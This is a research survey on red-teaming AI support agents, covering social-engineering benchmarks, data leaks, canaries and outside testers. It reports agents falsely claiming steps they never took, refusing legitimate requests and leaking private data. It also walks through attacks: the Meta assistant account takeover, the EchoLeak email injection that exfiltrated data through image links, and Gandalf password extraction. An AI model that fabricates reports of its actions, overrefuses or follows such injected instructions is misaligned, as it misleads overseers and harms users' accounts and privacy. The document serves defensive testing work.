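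### Agents with money to lose

He and colleagues built the Social Engineering Attack Benchmark (SEA) to test agents against requests of this second kind. The agent manages a simulated person's affairs through more than 30 applications, including payments, shopping, messages and a password manager. GPT-5.4 plays an attacker who poses as, for example, the person's mother needing money for a hospital visit. The attacker can send messages but cannot alter the agent's instructions or the results of its tools. The researchers wrote 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, drawing on documented frauds and advice from anti-fraud specialists.

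An attack counts as successful only if the logs show that the agent made an unauthorised transfer or leaked credentials. The logs also record how much money it lost. Every model failed some of the tasks. On the Chinese ones, the attack success rate ranged from 16.9% to 84.3% across eleven models, with an average of about 54%. On the English ones, it ranged from 38.8% to 94.4% across ten. The worst single conversation cost more than ¥40,000. Seven of the models give an idea of the spread:

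| Model | Chinese | Chinese, with prompt injection | English | Claims checked (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | not tested | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 9.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 31.6% |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4% | 85.6% | 94.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 9.9% |

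The last column shows how often agents used their tools to check a claim when they could, for example by phoning the mother. Every agent did so less than a third of the time. DeepSeek v4 checked the most and still lost money or credentials in three-quarters of the tasks. A check helps only if it goes through a channel the attacker does not control. In the hardest tasks, an accomplice answered the phone and confirmed the story, and some agents then went ahead with more confidence than before.

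The researchers report a sharp rise in successful attacks at the third of four difficulty levels, where the agent can no longer contact anyone to confirm the attacker's story. They conclude that being able to verify is the main defence. But at that level the attacker also knows far more about the victim and makes a longer series of requests, so the design does not show which change caused the rise.

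In one recurring failure, the attacker obtained a small sum, such as a ¥50 registration fee, and worked up to ¥3,000 or more. In another, the agent opened a fraudulent web page, fetched the user's real password from the password manager and entered it. Agents also falsely claimed to have taken steps such as calling the police, so a tester who read only the chat would have credited them with precautions they never took. He et al. counted 195 false claims of action by Opus 4.6 over the 160 Chinese tasks, and 54 by GPT-6.

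In the prompt injection condition, the attacker's messages also included direct commands to the agent. This made GPT-5.4 much more vulnerable and Opus 4.6 less so, perhaps because the commands made the attack easier to recognize. He and colleagues conclude that resistance to social engineering and to technical attacks are independent abilities, which seems too strong, since the four models that did worst without injection also did worst with it. But GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 swapped ranks, so the shop could choose the wrong model if it tested only one kind of attack.

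Average losses usually fell when the attacker added injection. Qwen3-8B lost ¥891 per task instead of ¥3,536, because the injected commands tended to cut short the slow build-up to larger sums. A red team that counted only successful attacks would have missed the drop.

Each task took a person about an hour to design. When language models designed the tasks instead, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded at most 31.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the human-designed tasks. The model-designed tasks tended to open with requests for implausibly large sums and to include details that did not exist in the victim's records. The models had received only a subject area and a difficulty level, so better instructions might narrow the gap. For now, it makes sense for a red team to have someone who knows fraud write the plan, even if a model then carries out the conversation.

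SEA uses only text, has a single model play every attacker, and simulates applications without protections that real ones often have, such as delayed payments and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). Its success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a real bank customer's agent would lose money.

### Whether stronger models resist better

Newer and larger models generally resist social engineering better, but not reliably. On the Chinese tasks, GPT-6 had the lowest attack success rate and Qwen3-8B, a small model, had the highest. However, 27 attacks succeeded against GPT-6 and 29 against the older GPT-5.4, a difference well within chance. In English, Seed 2.0 did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more than twice as often in English as in Chinese, while Gemini 3.1 resisted attacks better in English.

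A low attack success rate can also come from refusing too much, and a shop would soon stop using an assistant that turned away half its honest customers. He et al. gave the agents legitimate requests from real contacts, and GPT-5.4 refused 45% of them. Adding safety instructions to its system prompt cut successful attacks on the Chinese tasks to 0.6%, but raised refusals of legitimate requests to 55%. With the same instructions, 16.3% of the English attacks still succeeded, as did 45% of the Chinese attacks that included prompt injection.

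Targeted training helped a weak model more than its size would suggest. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in the simulated environment, rewarding it for checking claims and penalising it for dangerous actions. The attack success rate fell from 84.3% to 38.8%, close to the rate for Opus 4.6, and the model refused only 5% of legitimate requests. But GPT-5.4 was the attacker in both training and testing, so the model may have learned to resist that attacker in particular.

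Meincke and colleagues also compared their results with those of an earlier study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). Across 28,000 conversations in that study, persuasion raised the compliance of GPT-4o mini, an older model without a reasoning step, from about 33% to 72%. The increase for the three newer models was less than half as large. Their written reasoning sometimes included a description of the tactic, such as a remark that the user was trying to flatter the model. But the request in the earlier study was much milder, for the model to insult the user, so it is unknown how much of the difference is due to the models' progress.

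### Agents that deceive other agents

Boots ran 1,260 simulated episodes in which an agent prepared a short brief about an event or a resource with help from other agents. In the attacks, a hostile agent pressed it to release the brief to outsiders without the user's approval. Ordinary software blocked unapproved releases, so Boots counted the agent's requests to release the brief as well as the outcomes.

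One experiment tested an appeal to a previous agreement. In both versions the agent had agreed to help prepare the brief, and in one the hostile agent cited this agreement as a reason to release the brief. Unauthorised requests rose from 26 of 60 episodes to 58 of 60, although the facts in the brief were correct and the user's permissions had not changed. In the example Boots prints, however, the appeal replaced a sentence asking the agent to consider the proposal on its merits, so some of the increase may come from removing that sentence.

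A claim of authority made no measurable difference, but the experiment could not have shown one. Without approval, the agent asked to release the brief in all 60 episodes, whether or not the hostile agent claimed authority. It never marked an unsupported figure as verified, with or without the claim.

Boots also tested defences. Showing the agent where each report came from raised violations from 47.5% to 76.25%. Telling it to check evidence and permissions, and giving it the results of automatic checks on the evidence, reduced them to 15%. Every agent in these episodes was who it claimed to be. Similarly, the shop could confirm that a message comes from the courier's agent and still have no reason to think that agent is allowed to approve compensation. Boots treats identity, evidence and permission as separate questions, and a test should score them separately.

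In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), deception spread as agents repeated one another's reports. Agents accepted unsupported claims in 78.3% of cases when several publishers repeated one source and in 75.0% when there was a single publisher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They repaired 36 of 63 reports when a correction named the later reports that relied on the false one, compared with 16 of 63 after a general correction.

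Both studies used Qwen3-4B, a very small model, so their percentages probably do not carry over to the agents that large companies use. But stronger models can also be manipulated. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that deception worked much better than persuasion or threats when agents built on leading models negotiated meeting times.

### The Meta support assistant

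In March 2026 Meta launched an AI support assistant that could help people regain access to their Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for using the assistant to take over other people's accounts began to spread on Telegram on 31 May. In a video that pro-Iranian hackers released there, the attacker disguised their location to appear close to the account's owner and asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to the new address, and the attacker used it to reset the password. The hackers said the method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication.

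Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in a letter of 5 June, its *Incident Notification* (2026), that it had discovered the flaw on 31 May and disabled the tool the same day. The *Data Breach Notices* (2026) of the Maine Attorney General's Office list the date of the breach as 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta's discovery, and the number of people affected as 20,225. Tangermann's *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media about Telegram messages suggesting that the flaw had existed for several months.

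News outlets disagreed about whether 20,225 is a minimum or a maximum. This Week in Security called it a minimum, SecurityWeek reported that the true number could be smaller, and The Decoder used both "up to" and "at least" in the same article. Meta's letter supports reading it as a maximum. The company counted users who had no two-factor authentication, whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. It calls its count of 37 people in Nebraska an upper bound because the real owners may have made some of the resets themselves. SecurityWeek applies the same reasoning to the total.

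Whether Meta has fixed the problem also remains in dispute. A spokesperson said on Monday 1 June that it had, but users reported further takeovers the next day, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked (The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*). Meta confirmed that hackers had taken over the Obama White House's dormant account but disputed that they had used this method.

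### Persuasion or a missing check

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecommunications company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff, and as vulnerable to persuasion and trickery. Much about the attack supports his view. The attackers pretended to own the accounts, used a false location to support the claim, and made their request in conversation. The assistant acted on it. A careful human employee might have asked why the owner of a famous account suddenly wanted to use an unfamiliar address.

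According to Meta's letter, the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended", but a bug in a separate piece of code meant that the system did not compare the address the user supplied with the one on the account. The system therefore sent a password reset link to the wrong address instead of rejecting the request. If this is right, the attackers could have got the same result with an ordinary web form. Meta had only just launched the AI product, so it has an interest in presenting the failure as an ordinary bug. Its explanation also implies that the company intended the assistant to accept an address from a stranger and rely on other software to check it.

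The missing check still explains the attack better than persuasion does. Neither Krebs on Security nor The Next Web describes an assistant that refused at first and then gave in, and the reported attack needed no elaborate story. The attackers used social engineering, because they lied about who they were, but the assistant seems to have resisted very little. Multi-factor authentication, the protection that reportedly worked, did not depend on the assistant's judgement.

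### What each reading implies for a test

If the main danger is persuasion, the shop needs an experiment like that of Meincke and colleagues. Testers would make the same request with and without a cue such as urgency, repeat each version many times, and compare the compliance rates. They would also run long conversations in which the requests escalate. The results would help the shop choose a model or improve the model's instructions.

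A missing check is much easier to find. One tester, using an invented customer's account, asks for a password reset link to be sent to an address that is not on file. If the link arrives, the tester doesn't need a cleverer story. The tester can then send the same request directly to the reset function, bypassing the model. The function should reject this request too, as well as any that arrives through the assistant or a web form, whatever route it takes. Meta had said at the launch that it was rigorously testing its AI support systems, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). A successful test of the assistant's conversation could still have missed a fault in the code behind it.

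Testers should therefore try the plain request first. If it always succeeds, persuasion can't improve the result, just as the claim of authority couldn't in Boots's experiment. If it fails, testers should find out whether the model refused or the code blocked it. If only the model refused, a better story or repeated attempts may succeed. If the code blocked the request, a story can't change that decision, but it may still get the assistant to try another route, such as changing the address on file first or passing a misleading summary to a human colleague.

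In either case, testers should check the underlying systems to see where the reset link went and whether money moved, because an agent's report that it blocked a request can be false. Some of the honest customers in the test should have forgotten a password or changed their phone number.

Those customers make account recovery difficult to secure. Meta plans to relaunch the tool with a check that the email address matches the account's existing information. That would stop the reported attack, but it would not help owners who have lost access to their old address, and they are among those who most need account recovery. A person or a model will have to decide whether to accept other evidence from them, and an attacker can try to persuade that person or model.

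## Sensitive information and proof that it leaked

A leak is the disclosure of information to someone who is not entitled to it. The shop's assistant can tell a customer that her sofa will arrive at 14 Mill Lane on Tuesday, but if it sends the same sentence to a thief who has found her order number, it has leaked her address. Testers therefore need to know who received the reply and what that person had a right to see.

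Helen Nissenbaum introduced this approach to privacy, called contextual integrity, in 2004. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. The courier may have the customer's address to deliver the sofa, but may not sell the address to a carpet cleaner. The OWASP Top 10 instead refers to exposure through an unauthorised channel, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. But the thief can also use the shop's chat window, which is an authorised channel.

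### What can leak, and how it gets out

When language models only answered questions, a company could try to protect private data by filtering the answers. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, explain why this no longer works for agents. An agent can also disclose information in the database queries it writes, the requests it sends to tools, its messages to other agents and the notes it saves to memory. For the shop, the main risks look like this:

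| Information | Example | Route out | Control that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden context (text the model sees but the user should not) | Internal refund rules in the system prompt | The model repeats or paraphrases it | Keep secrets out of it |
| Retrieved documents | A memo on supplier prices | The search ignores permissions and the model quotes the result | Check the user's permissions before the search returns anything |
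| Another user's records | A stranger's address | The model requests the wrong record, or too many | Let the database return only the logged-in customer's records |
| Stored memory | An illness mentioned in an old chat | A note from one customer's session turns up in another's | Keep a separate memory for each customer |
| Credentials | The password for the payment service | The model puts it in a reply, a tool request or a web address | Have ordinary software hold and use it, so that the model never receives it |
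| Training data | Old support emails | The model repeats text it has memorised | Remove personal data before training |

Most of these controls keep the information away from the model, so they don't depend on the model withholding it. This is harder when the agent needs the information for its task. For example, an agent that researches a market for a company may have to read internal plans and then search the web. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) reports that agents built on six open models often revealed company information through their searches. Each search could look harmless, but someone who saw them all could work out what the company was planning. Training the agents only to do the task better made the problem worse.

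Permission checks cannot protect training data that the model has memorised, because every customer talks to the same model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, consider the risk especially high in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset, because the model usually goes through the same examples several times. In *Leaking LoRa* (2025), researchers planted 200 passwords in a model and recovered 37 of them. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the result, reduces this risk but can make the model less useful.

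### Hard cases for the definition

A model that is asked for a password may invent one, and if that password opens nothing, there was no leak. The right format alone is weak evidence of a leak, since models are good at producing text in the right format. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work that filtered candidate keys by checking, among other things, whether they had appeared in the history of public code. The shop's testers can ask the developers to compare the output with the real password. They should not try the output password on the live payment service.

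The same caution applies to system prompts. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) scored each extracted prompt against the true text. In one example, GPT-4 gave away the whole prompt. In another, the output contained only 22% of the prompt's tokens and missed the point of the task.

A fact that is already public cannot leak, but people often treat private details connected to it as public too. A customer's address may be in a public register, but the assistant still leaks private information if it confirms that the person living there has just bought a £3,000 television. Collecting public facts can also do harm. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks beyond memorisation, treats gathering scattered online information about a person as a separate kind of privacy incident. Under this report's definition, that would be a leak only if the assistant added something the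 asker was not entitled to know.

Harmless answers can also add up to a private fact. Suppose the assistant will tell anyone with an order number which street the van is going to, when it will arrive, and whether the customer asked the driver to leave the parcel outside. Someone who asks all three questions knows where to find an unattended parcel. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studied this problem by splitting each private fact between several agents, so that none could reveal it alone. When each agent reasoned about what the asker might be trying to infer, less leaked, but the agents became noticeably worse at legitimate tasks. Letting the agents consult each other gave a better balance. It seems best to write down the protected fact before a test and score the conversation as a whole, counting a leak if the tester can state the fact only with the help of the answers.

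Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, treat any extraction of a system prompt as a breach of confidentiality, because a competitor could copy the application or an attacker could learn how it works. But the prompt in their own test application said little more than that the assistant was helpful and could list, read and discuss documents, which a user would have found out within minutes. Extracting such a prompt shows that the model does not keep its instructions confidential, but the disclosure itself does almost no harm. The shop's £50 refund limit is a less clear case, because it seems harmless but a fraudster who knows it can ask for £45. A report should therefore explain what someone could do with the extracted text, and the severity rating should be low if they could do nothing with it.

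### Canaries, test accounts and logs

A canary is a unique false record that testers plant in a system so that its appearance in an output proves a leak. *ContextLeak* (2025) used three kinds: a string of 64 random hexadecimal digits, a false statement such as "the sun rises in the west", and a string of rare tokens. The random string will not appear by chance. A false statement looks more natural but is easier to guess, so it is weaker proof. For the shop, a realistic record containing a random code looks natural and is hard to guess.

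A canary proves different things depending on where the testers put it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by agents, uses the same canary in its public code and its unpublished test questions. A model that reproduces the canary may have trained only on the public code. If the model's developers never had access to that code, the private questions have probably leaked. The shop can avoid this ambiguity by planting a different canary in each place, so that the canary that appears identifies the source.

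To find a leaked canary, *AgentFairBench* looks first for an exact match and then for a near match, using the similarity score 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other and *n* is the length of the longer string. A 28-character canary with one wrong character scores 1 − 1/28, or about 0.96. Near matching catches typing errors but not deliberate disguise. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) lists ways a planted credential can leave a system without matching the original, including encoding, reversal, paraphrase and release in small pieces over many turns.

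Gakh and Bahsi tested two open-source security tools, Vigil and Rebuff, that place a random word, called a canary, in front of the system prompt and raise an alarm if it appears in a reply. The researchers had collected 11,000 attacks that reliably extracted the system prompt from their application, and neither tool's canary check was effective at detecting them. A canary in a reply is strong evidence of a leak, but a model can repeat its instructions and leave out the canary, so not finding one is only weak evidence of safety.

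Test accounts let testers know what each user was entitled to see. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), a paper on auditing whether a provider trains on customers' private documents, describes the basic procedure. The auditor opens an account, uploads a marked document, asks a question that matches it, and checks that the system retrieved it. To test for leaks between customers, the shop also needs an account that should not be able to see the document.

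Server logs show which records the software fetched, for which account, and what it sent to which tool, details the tester cannot see in the chat. They can show that a private record reached the model even if the model then refused to repeat it.

### An example with two accounts and one canary

Suppose the testers invent two customers, Ruth and Tom, in a copy of the shop's system. In the delivery note for Ruth's order, they put a parcel-locker code of nine random letters and digits. There are about 100 trillion such codes, so the assistant could not plausibly guess it. The testers also search the rest of the system to make sure the code appears nowhere else.

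They log in as Ruth and ask for the code, and the assistant should give it. If it doesn't, the test can't continue, because a later failure to give the code to Tom might only mean that the assistant can't find delivery notes.

Next they open a new session as Tom and ask about Ruth's order, first plainly and then with a false story. They must never type the code themselves. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, note that a check that looks only at outputs can count text that the model merely repeated from the question. After each attempt the testers compare the reply with the log:

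| Reply to Tom | Log of Tom's session | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's code | The software fetched Ruth's note | A leak, caused by a missing permission check |
| Ruth's code | No sign of Ruth's note | A leak by another route, perhaps shared memory |
| A different code | No sign of Ruth's note | The model invented it |
| A refusal | The software fetched Ruth's note | No leak to Tom, but only the model prevented one |
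| A refusal | No sign of Ruth's note | This attempt failed |

If the model refused after the software had fetched the note, the shop should still fix the permission check. A tester without access to the logs would have recorded the refusal as a pass.

A failed attempt to extract a secret is only weak evidence that other prompts would fail too. To measure how much a limited search can miss, Feng and Stiller planted secrets in language models and ran a fixed set of 4,096 prompts for each secret. In 30 combinations of secret and model, at least one prompt made the model reveal the secret. A tester who tried 256 of the prompts at random would have missed every leak in about 41% of those combinations. If only one of the 4,096 prompts works, 256 random tries will miss it 94% of the time, and if ten work, they will miss all ten about 52% of the time. The models in this comparison always gave the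 same output to the same prompt, so repeating the failed prompts would not have helped.

Feng and Stiller also proved that ruling out leaks is hard, although anyone can quickly check a leak once it has been found. For an arbitrary model with predictable outputs, showing that no prompt up to a given length causes a leak is co-NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Feng and Stiller did find efficient methods for some very restricted kinds of model. The shop's customers can type far more than 4,096 different things, so the permission check, which developers can inspect directly, gives better assurance than any number of failed attempts to cause a leak.

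### Benchmarks of private information

Agents also disclose private information when nobody is attacking them. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks involving applications such as email, calendars and Slack. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks an agent to email a manager an update on job candidates. The files contain a note about one candidate's criminal record, which the coordinator is allowed to see but the manager is not. An agent built on GPT-6 Astra included the note in the email.

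For each task the researchers specified which facts were private, who must not receive them, and which other facts were enough to complete the task. They used a language model, GPT-5.4, to help draw up these rules, kept a fact on the private list only if simulated people with strict, moderate and relaxed views of privacy all objected to its disclosure, and checked the result against privacy laws. The instructions to the agent never asked for the private facts, but encouraged thoroughness, for example by asking for the exact wording of the source. GPT-5.4 also served as the judge: it decided whether a private fact had reached the wrong person and identified the step at which it happened. Six of the 12 results show the range:

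| Agent software and model | Tasks completed | Leaked in a single run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-6 Astra | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

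All the agents did the tasks well but still leaked private information. The software around the model also mattered, as the share of tasks in which Claude Opus 5 leaked information was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code. On average, agents leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They seem to recognise information that looks sensitive but miss information that is sensitive only because of who will read it.

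The percentages do not measure how often agents leak in ordinary work, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which another agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked something. The agents also never saw the judge's scoring rules, whereas a company could tell its agent that managers must not receive background checks. People also disagree about some of the rules. A human reviewer who checked 50 tasks agreed with 94.3% of the private labels but thought, for example, that an agent could reasonably tell hotel staff about some of a guest's preferences. Preferences had the highest leakage rate, 84.7%, so some of those leaks may be helpful service. In 92% of the 50 tasks, all of which came from a single agent, the reviewer and the judging model agreed on whether a leak had occurred.

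Other benchmarks define a leak differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. According to *PrivacyFlow*, the AgentDAM benchmark for web agents gives the agent sensitive data in its instructions and counts any use of it as a leak, whoever receives it. This measures whether an agent uses more data than it needs, but it would also count the shop's assistant telling Ruth her own address as a leak. Some tests only ask a model what it would do, which doesn't reliably predict how it acts. According to *IDP-Bench* (2026), models tested on the 2024 benchmark PrivacyLens often behaved differently as agents than when answering questions, and leading models leaked private information in more than a quarter of interactions.

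In most of these tests, the recipient is passive. The manager in the recruiting task, for example, doesn't press for more details. *Loyal Agents* (2026) instead gives the agent an opponent who probes for information to use against the agent's user. In *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents became more likely to disclose sensitive facts after seeing other agents do so. A shop whose assistant deals with fraudsters and with the courier's agent therefore still needs further tests after a good score on a benchmark with one agent and a passive recipient.

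### Games with a guarded password

Gandalf is an online game in which players try to extract a password from a language model. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, who work at the security company Lakera, used it for an experiment in October and November 2024 (*Gandalf the Red*, 2025). They randomly assigned players to one of three OpenAI models and one of three applications: a general chatbot, a summariser and a chatbot limited to certain topics. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players.

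A player wins a level by typing in the correct password, so the researchers don't need to judge whether a reply gave it away. This catches leaks that a search for the password would miss, such as a reply that spells it backwards. A similar competition in 2024 also counted correct guesses. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) prints the record of one winning conversation in which the model gave the secret as a list of numbers.

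The hardest level of Gandalf combined detailed instructions to the model, a filter for certain words and a second model that looked for malicious behaviour. Of the players who tried it, 2.9% beat the general chatbot, 6.3% the summariser and 6.4% the topic chatbot. Those who tried it were already skilled, because they had beaten each of the three defences separately. Players solved more levels on average against the general chatbot than against the other two, so its low figure at this level does not show that it was the safest. Weaker players probably dropped out earlier in the two harder versions, which left a stronger group at the last level.

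Pfister and colleagues also measured how the defences hindered legitimate users. Detailed security instructions shortened the model's answers to ordinary questions, even when it didn't refuse. Ending a session after three suspicious messages stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all the other defences, but it locked out some legitimate users whose questions looked suspicious.

The game gives good evidence that determined people can get a secret out of a model that has been told to keep it. It is less informative about other kinds of leak, as Pfister and colleagues acknowledge. The players knew there was a password, received hints about the defence and risked nothing by trying. The models date from 2024. Above all, the game requires the developer to give the model the secret, which a real application can often avoid. The shop's assistant doesn't need to know the payment password, and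 it needs Ruth's locker code only when Ruth is asking.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal a company's data by sending one of its employees an email. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak, was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's messages and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The email contained instructions to Copilot, worded as if meant for the employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. The instructions made Copilot put confidential details from those documents into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email.

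The attack got past a classifier for prompt injections, a filter for outside links and a list of approved websites. A researcher reported an earlier Copilot flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. That flaw also let an attacker put data from a victim's inbox into a link, but the victim had to click on it (*Trust No AI*, 2024).

EchoLeak is a useful test of the definition because Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. The permission check worked, so a test with two employees' accounts, like the one with Ruth and Tom, would have found nothing wrong. The answer went to the right person, but the information leaked because a copy went to somebody else at the same time. To detect this, testers would have needed to plant a canary in the employee's files, send an email from outside and run their own web server. The canary's arrival at the server would have proved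 the leak.

According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could have exposed anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files it had fetched. Aim Labs sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger, but Microsoft itself rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, higher than the 7.5 given by the US National Vulnerability Database (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026)). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and said no customers were affected.

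A single case like this proves that the route existed in a widely used product with several layers of defence, but it doesn't show how common such flaws are or how many attackers have found others. Victims may also have trouble discovering that data has leaked. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent in which a hidden instruction in an email made the agent send inbox data to an attacker's website. The request came from the agent's own servers, so it might never have appeared in the records of the user's browser or the company's computers. A company that rents its assistant should therefore ask the provider before an exercise whether it will share its server logs.

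## Outside specialists and the access they get

Outside specialists are testers who do not work for the organisation whose system they test. The researchers who discovered EchoLeak, for example, worked for Aim Labs, not Microsoft. Outsiders may know things the developer's staff don't, and they usually have less to lose if a finding delays a release. But they depend on the developer for access, and a tester given an early version without filters will learn different things from one given only the finished product.

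### Five kinds of outsider

Outsiders are paid for different things, which affects what they look for. The tendencies in the last column of this table are inferred from each group's task and pay, not from a count of findings.

| Outsider | Pay | Tends to find |
|---|---|---|
| Invited domain expert | A fee for time spent on a project | Wrong or dangerous answers that only a specialist would recognise |
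| Contracted security firm | A fee for an agreed exercise and report | Weaknesses in one application, including its tools and permissions |
| Independent evaluator | A fee or free use of the model, which some decline | What a model is capable of, and whether it hides this |
| Bounty hunter | A reward for each valid flaw | Single flaws of the kinds the rules reward |
| Public competitor | Prizes | Many working attacks on a fixed set of targets |

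Invited experts may have no background in AI. OpenAI (2023) invited people in fields such as chemistry, law, finance and child safety to apply to its Red Teaming Network, and did not require experience with language models. Members could contribute as little as five hours a year. The company pays them for each project, and they work under a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months in 2023. According to Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a collection of case studies from an industry body, the company taught the experts to jailbreak its model and gave them an interface without the usual monitoring. The experts found that the model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, though not often in most areas. Someone skilled only at jailbreaking could have extracted the same text without knowing whether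 it was correct. The shop might invite a former fraud investigator for the same reason.

A company of the shop's size would more likely hire a security firm, which can test the refund tool and its permissions as well as the chat. The shop could also offer bounties for reported flaws. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes bounty programmes at four large developers. Google's covers prompt injection and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. OpenAI's concentrates on security flaws in ChatGPT and its programming interface, and Anthropic's programme for model safety is open only by invitation. Bounty hunters are paid only for what they find, so they have little reason to test evenly or to record attacks that failed, and a month without reports doesn't show that a product is safe.

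### What OpenAI uses outsiders for

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it released the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024), a company white paper, gives four purposes for using them. The first is to discover new risks. The second is to stress-test safeguards. Testers of DALL-E found that "visual synonyms", harmless words for things that look like forbidden ones, could get sexual images past its defences, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. The third purpose is to bring in expertise, as when scientists assessed how well the o1 models could plan biology experiments. The fourth is to provide independent assessment, which can reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. This last benefit is limited when the developer chooses the testers, pays them and decides which findings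 to publish.

OpenAI's staff choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early results and know what the new model should be able to do. They then recruit specialists in those areas, who can add others. For GPT-4, the company prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own, while for DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. Ahmad and colleagues also recommend varying the team's professions, ages, countries and languages.

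The choice of red teamers affects the results. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledges that OpenAI's selection introduced biases and probably influenced how red teamers interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values. A shop that invited only security engineers would probably get many reports of injected commands and few of confusing advice on returns.

### The voice that changed

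GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, can hold a spoken conversation. In rare cases during testing, it imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) includes a recording in which the model bursts out with "No!" and continues its sentence in a voice similar to the tester's. A transcript would not have shown the change in voice, so a test designed for written replies could not have detected it.

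More than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages, tested the model between March and June 2024. At first, ten of them exchanged single messages with early versions. Thirty then tried versions with some safeguards, and 65 tested later versions in longer conversations. In the last phase, 65 testers talked to near-final versions in real time through the iPhone app.

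OpenAI trained the model to use approved voices and added a classifier that monitors the model's speech as it speaks and stops it if the voice changes. In internal tests, the classifier detected every meaningful change. About 4% of its alarms in English were false, and 5% in other languages. OpenAI still listed unnecessary refusals in non-English conversations as a problem to work on.

Voice imitation is a good example of a new risk because it did not require an attacker. A fraudster could exploit it, but a customer who heard the shop's assistant reply in her own voice would be alarmed even if the delivery date was right.

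### Four levels of access

OpenAI's testers of GPT-4o received several versions because each can answer different questions. Ahmad and colleagues set out four levels:

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | The model's emerging abilities and its risk before protection | It is harder to use, may understate what the finished model can do, and needs its own technical support |
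| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses when it should, and what later training has added | The released product will have different protections |
| Before release, with safeguards in the model and the system around it | Whether filters and other outer defences work too | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement that the live service has |
| After release | How the whole product behaves for users, including its tools | Users are already exposed to anything the testers find |

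The best level of access depends on the purpose of the test. If the shop gave a firm a version of its assistant without the £50 check, the firm's report might list dozens of large refunds that the finished software would have blocked. The shop would learn how much it depends on that check, but the developers might have nothing to fix. Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings from early versions can be out of date by release.

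The interface also affects what testers can do and see. Direct API access lets them send thousands of messages automatically, while the ordinary app shows them what a customer would see. OpenAI has built a platform that displays several replies side by side. Testers' instructions may be open-ended or may specify the threat model and the format for findings.

### The limits OpenAI admits

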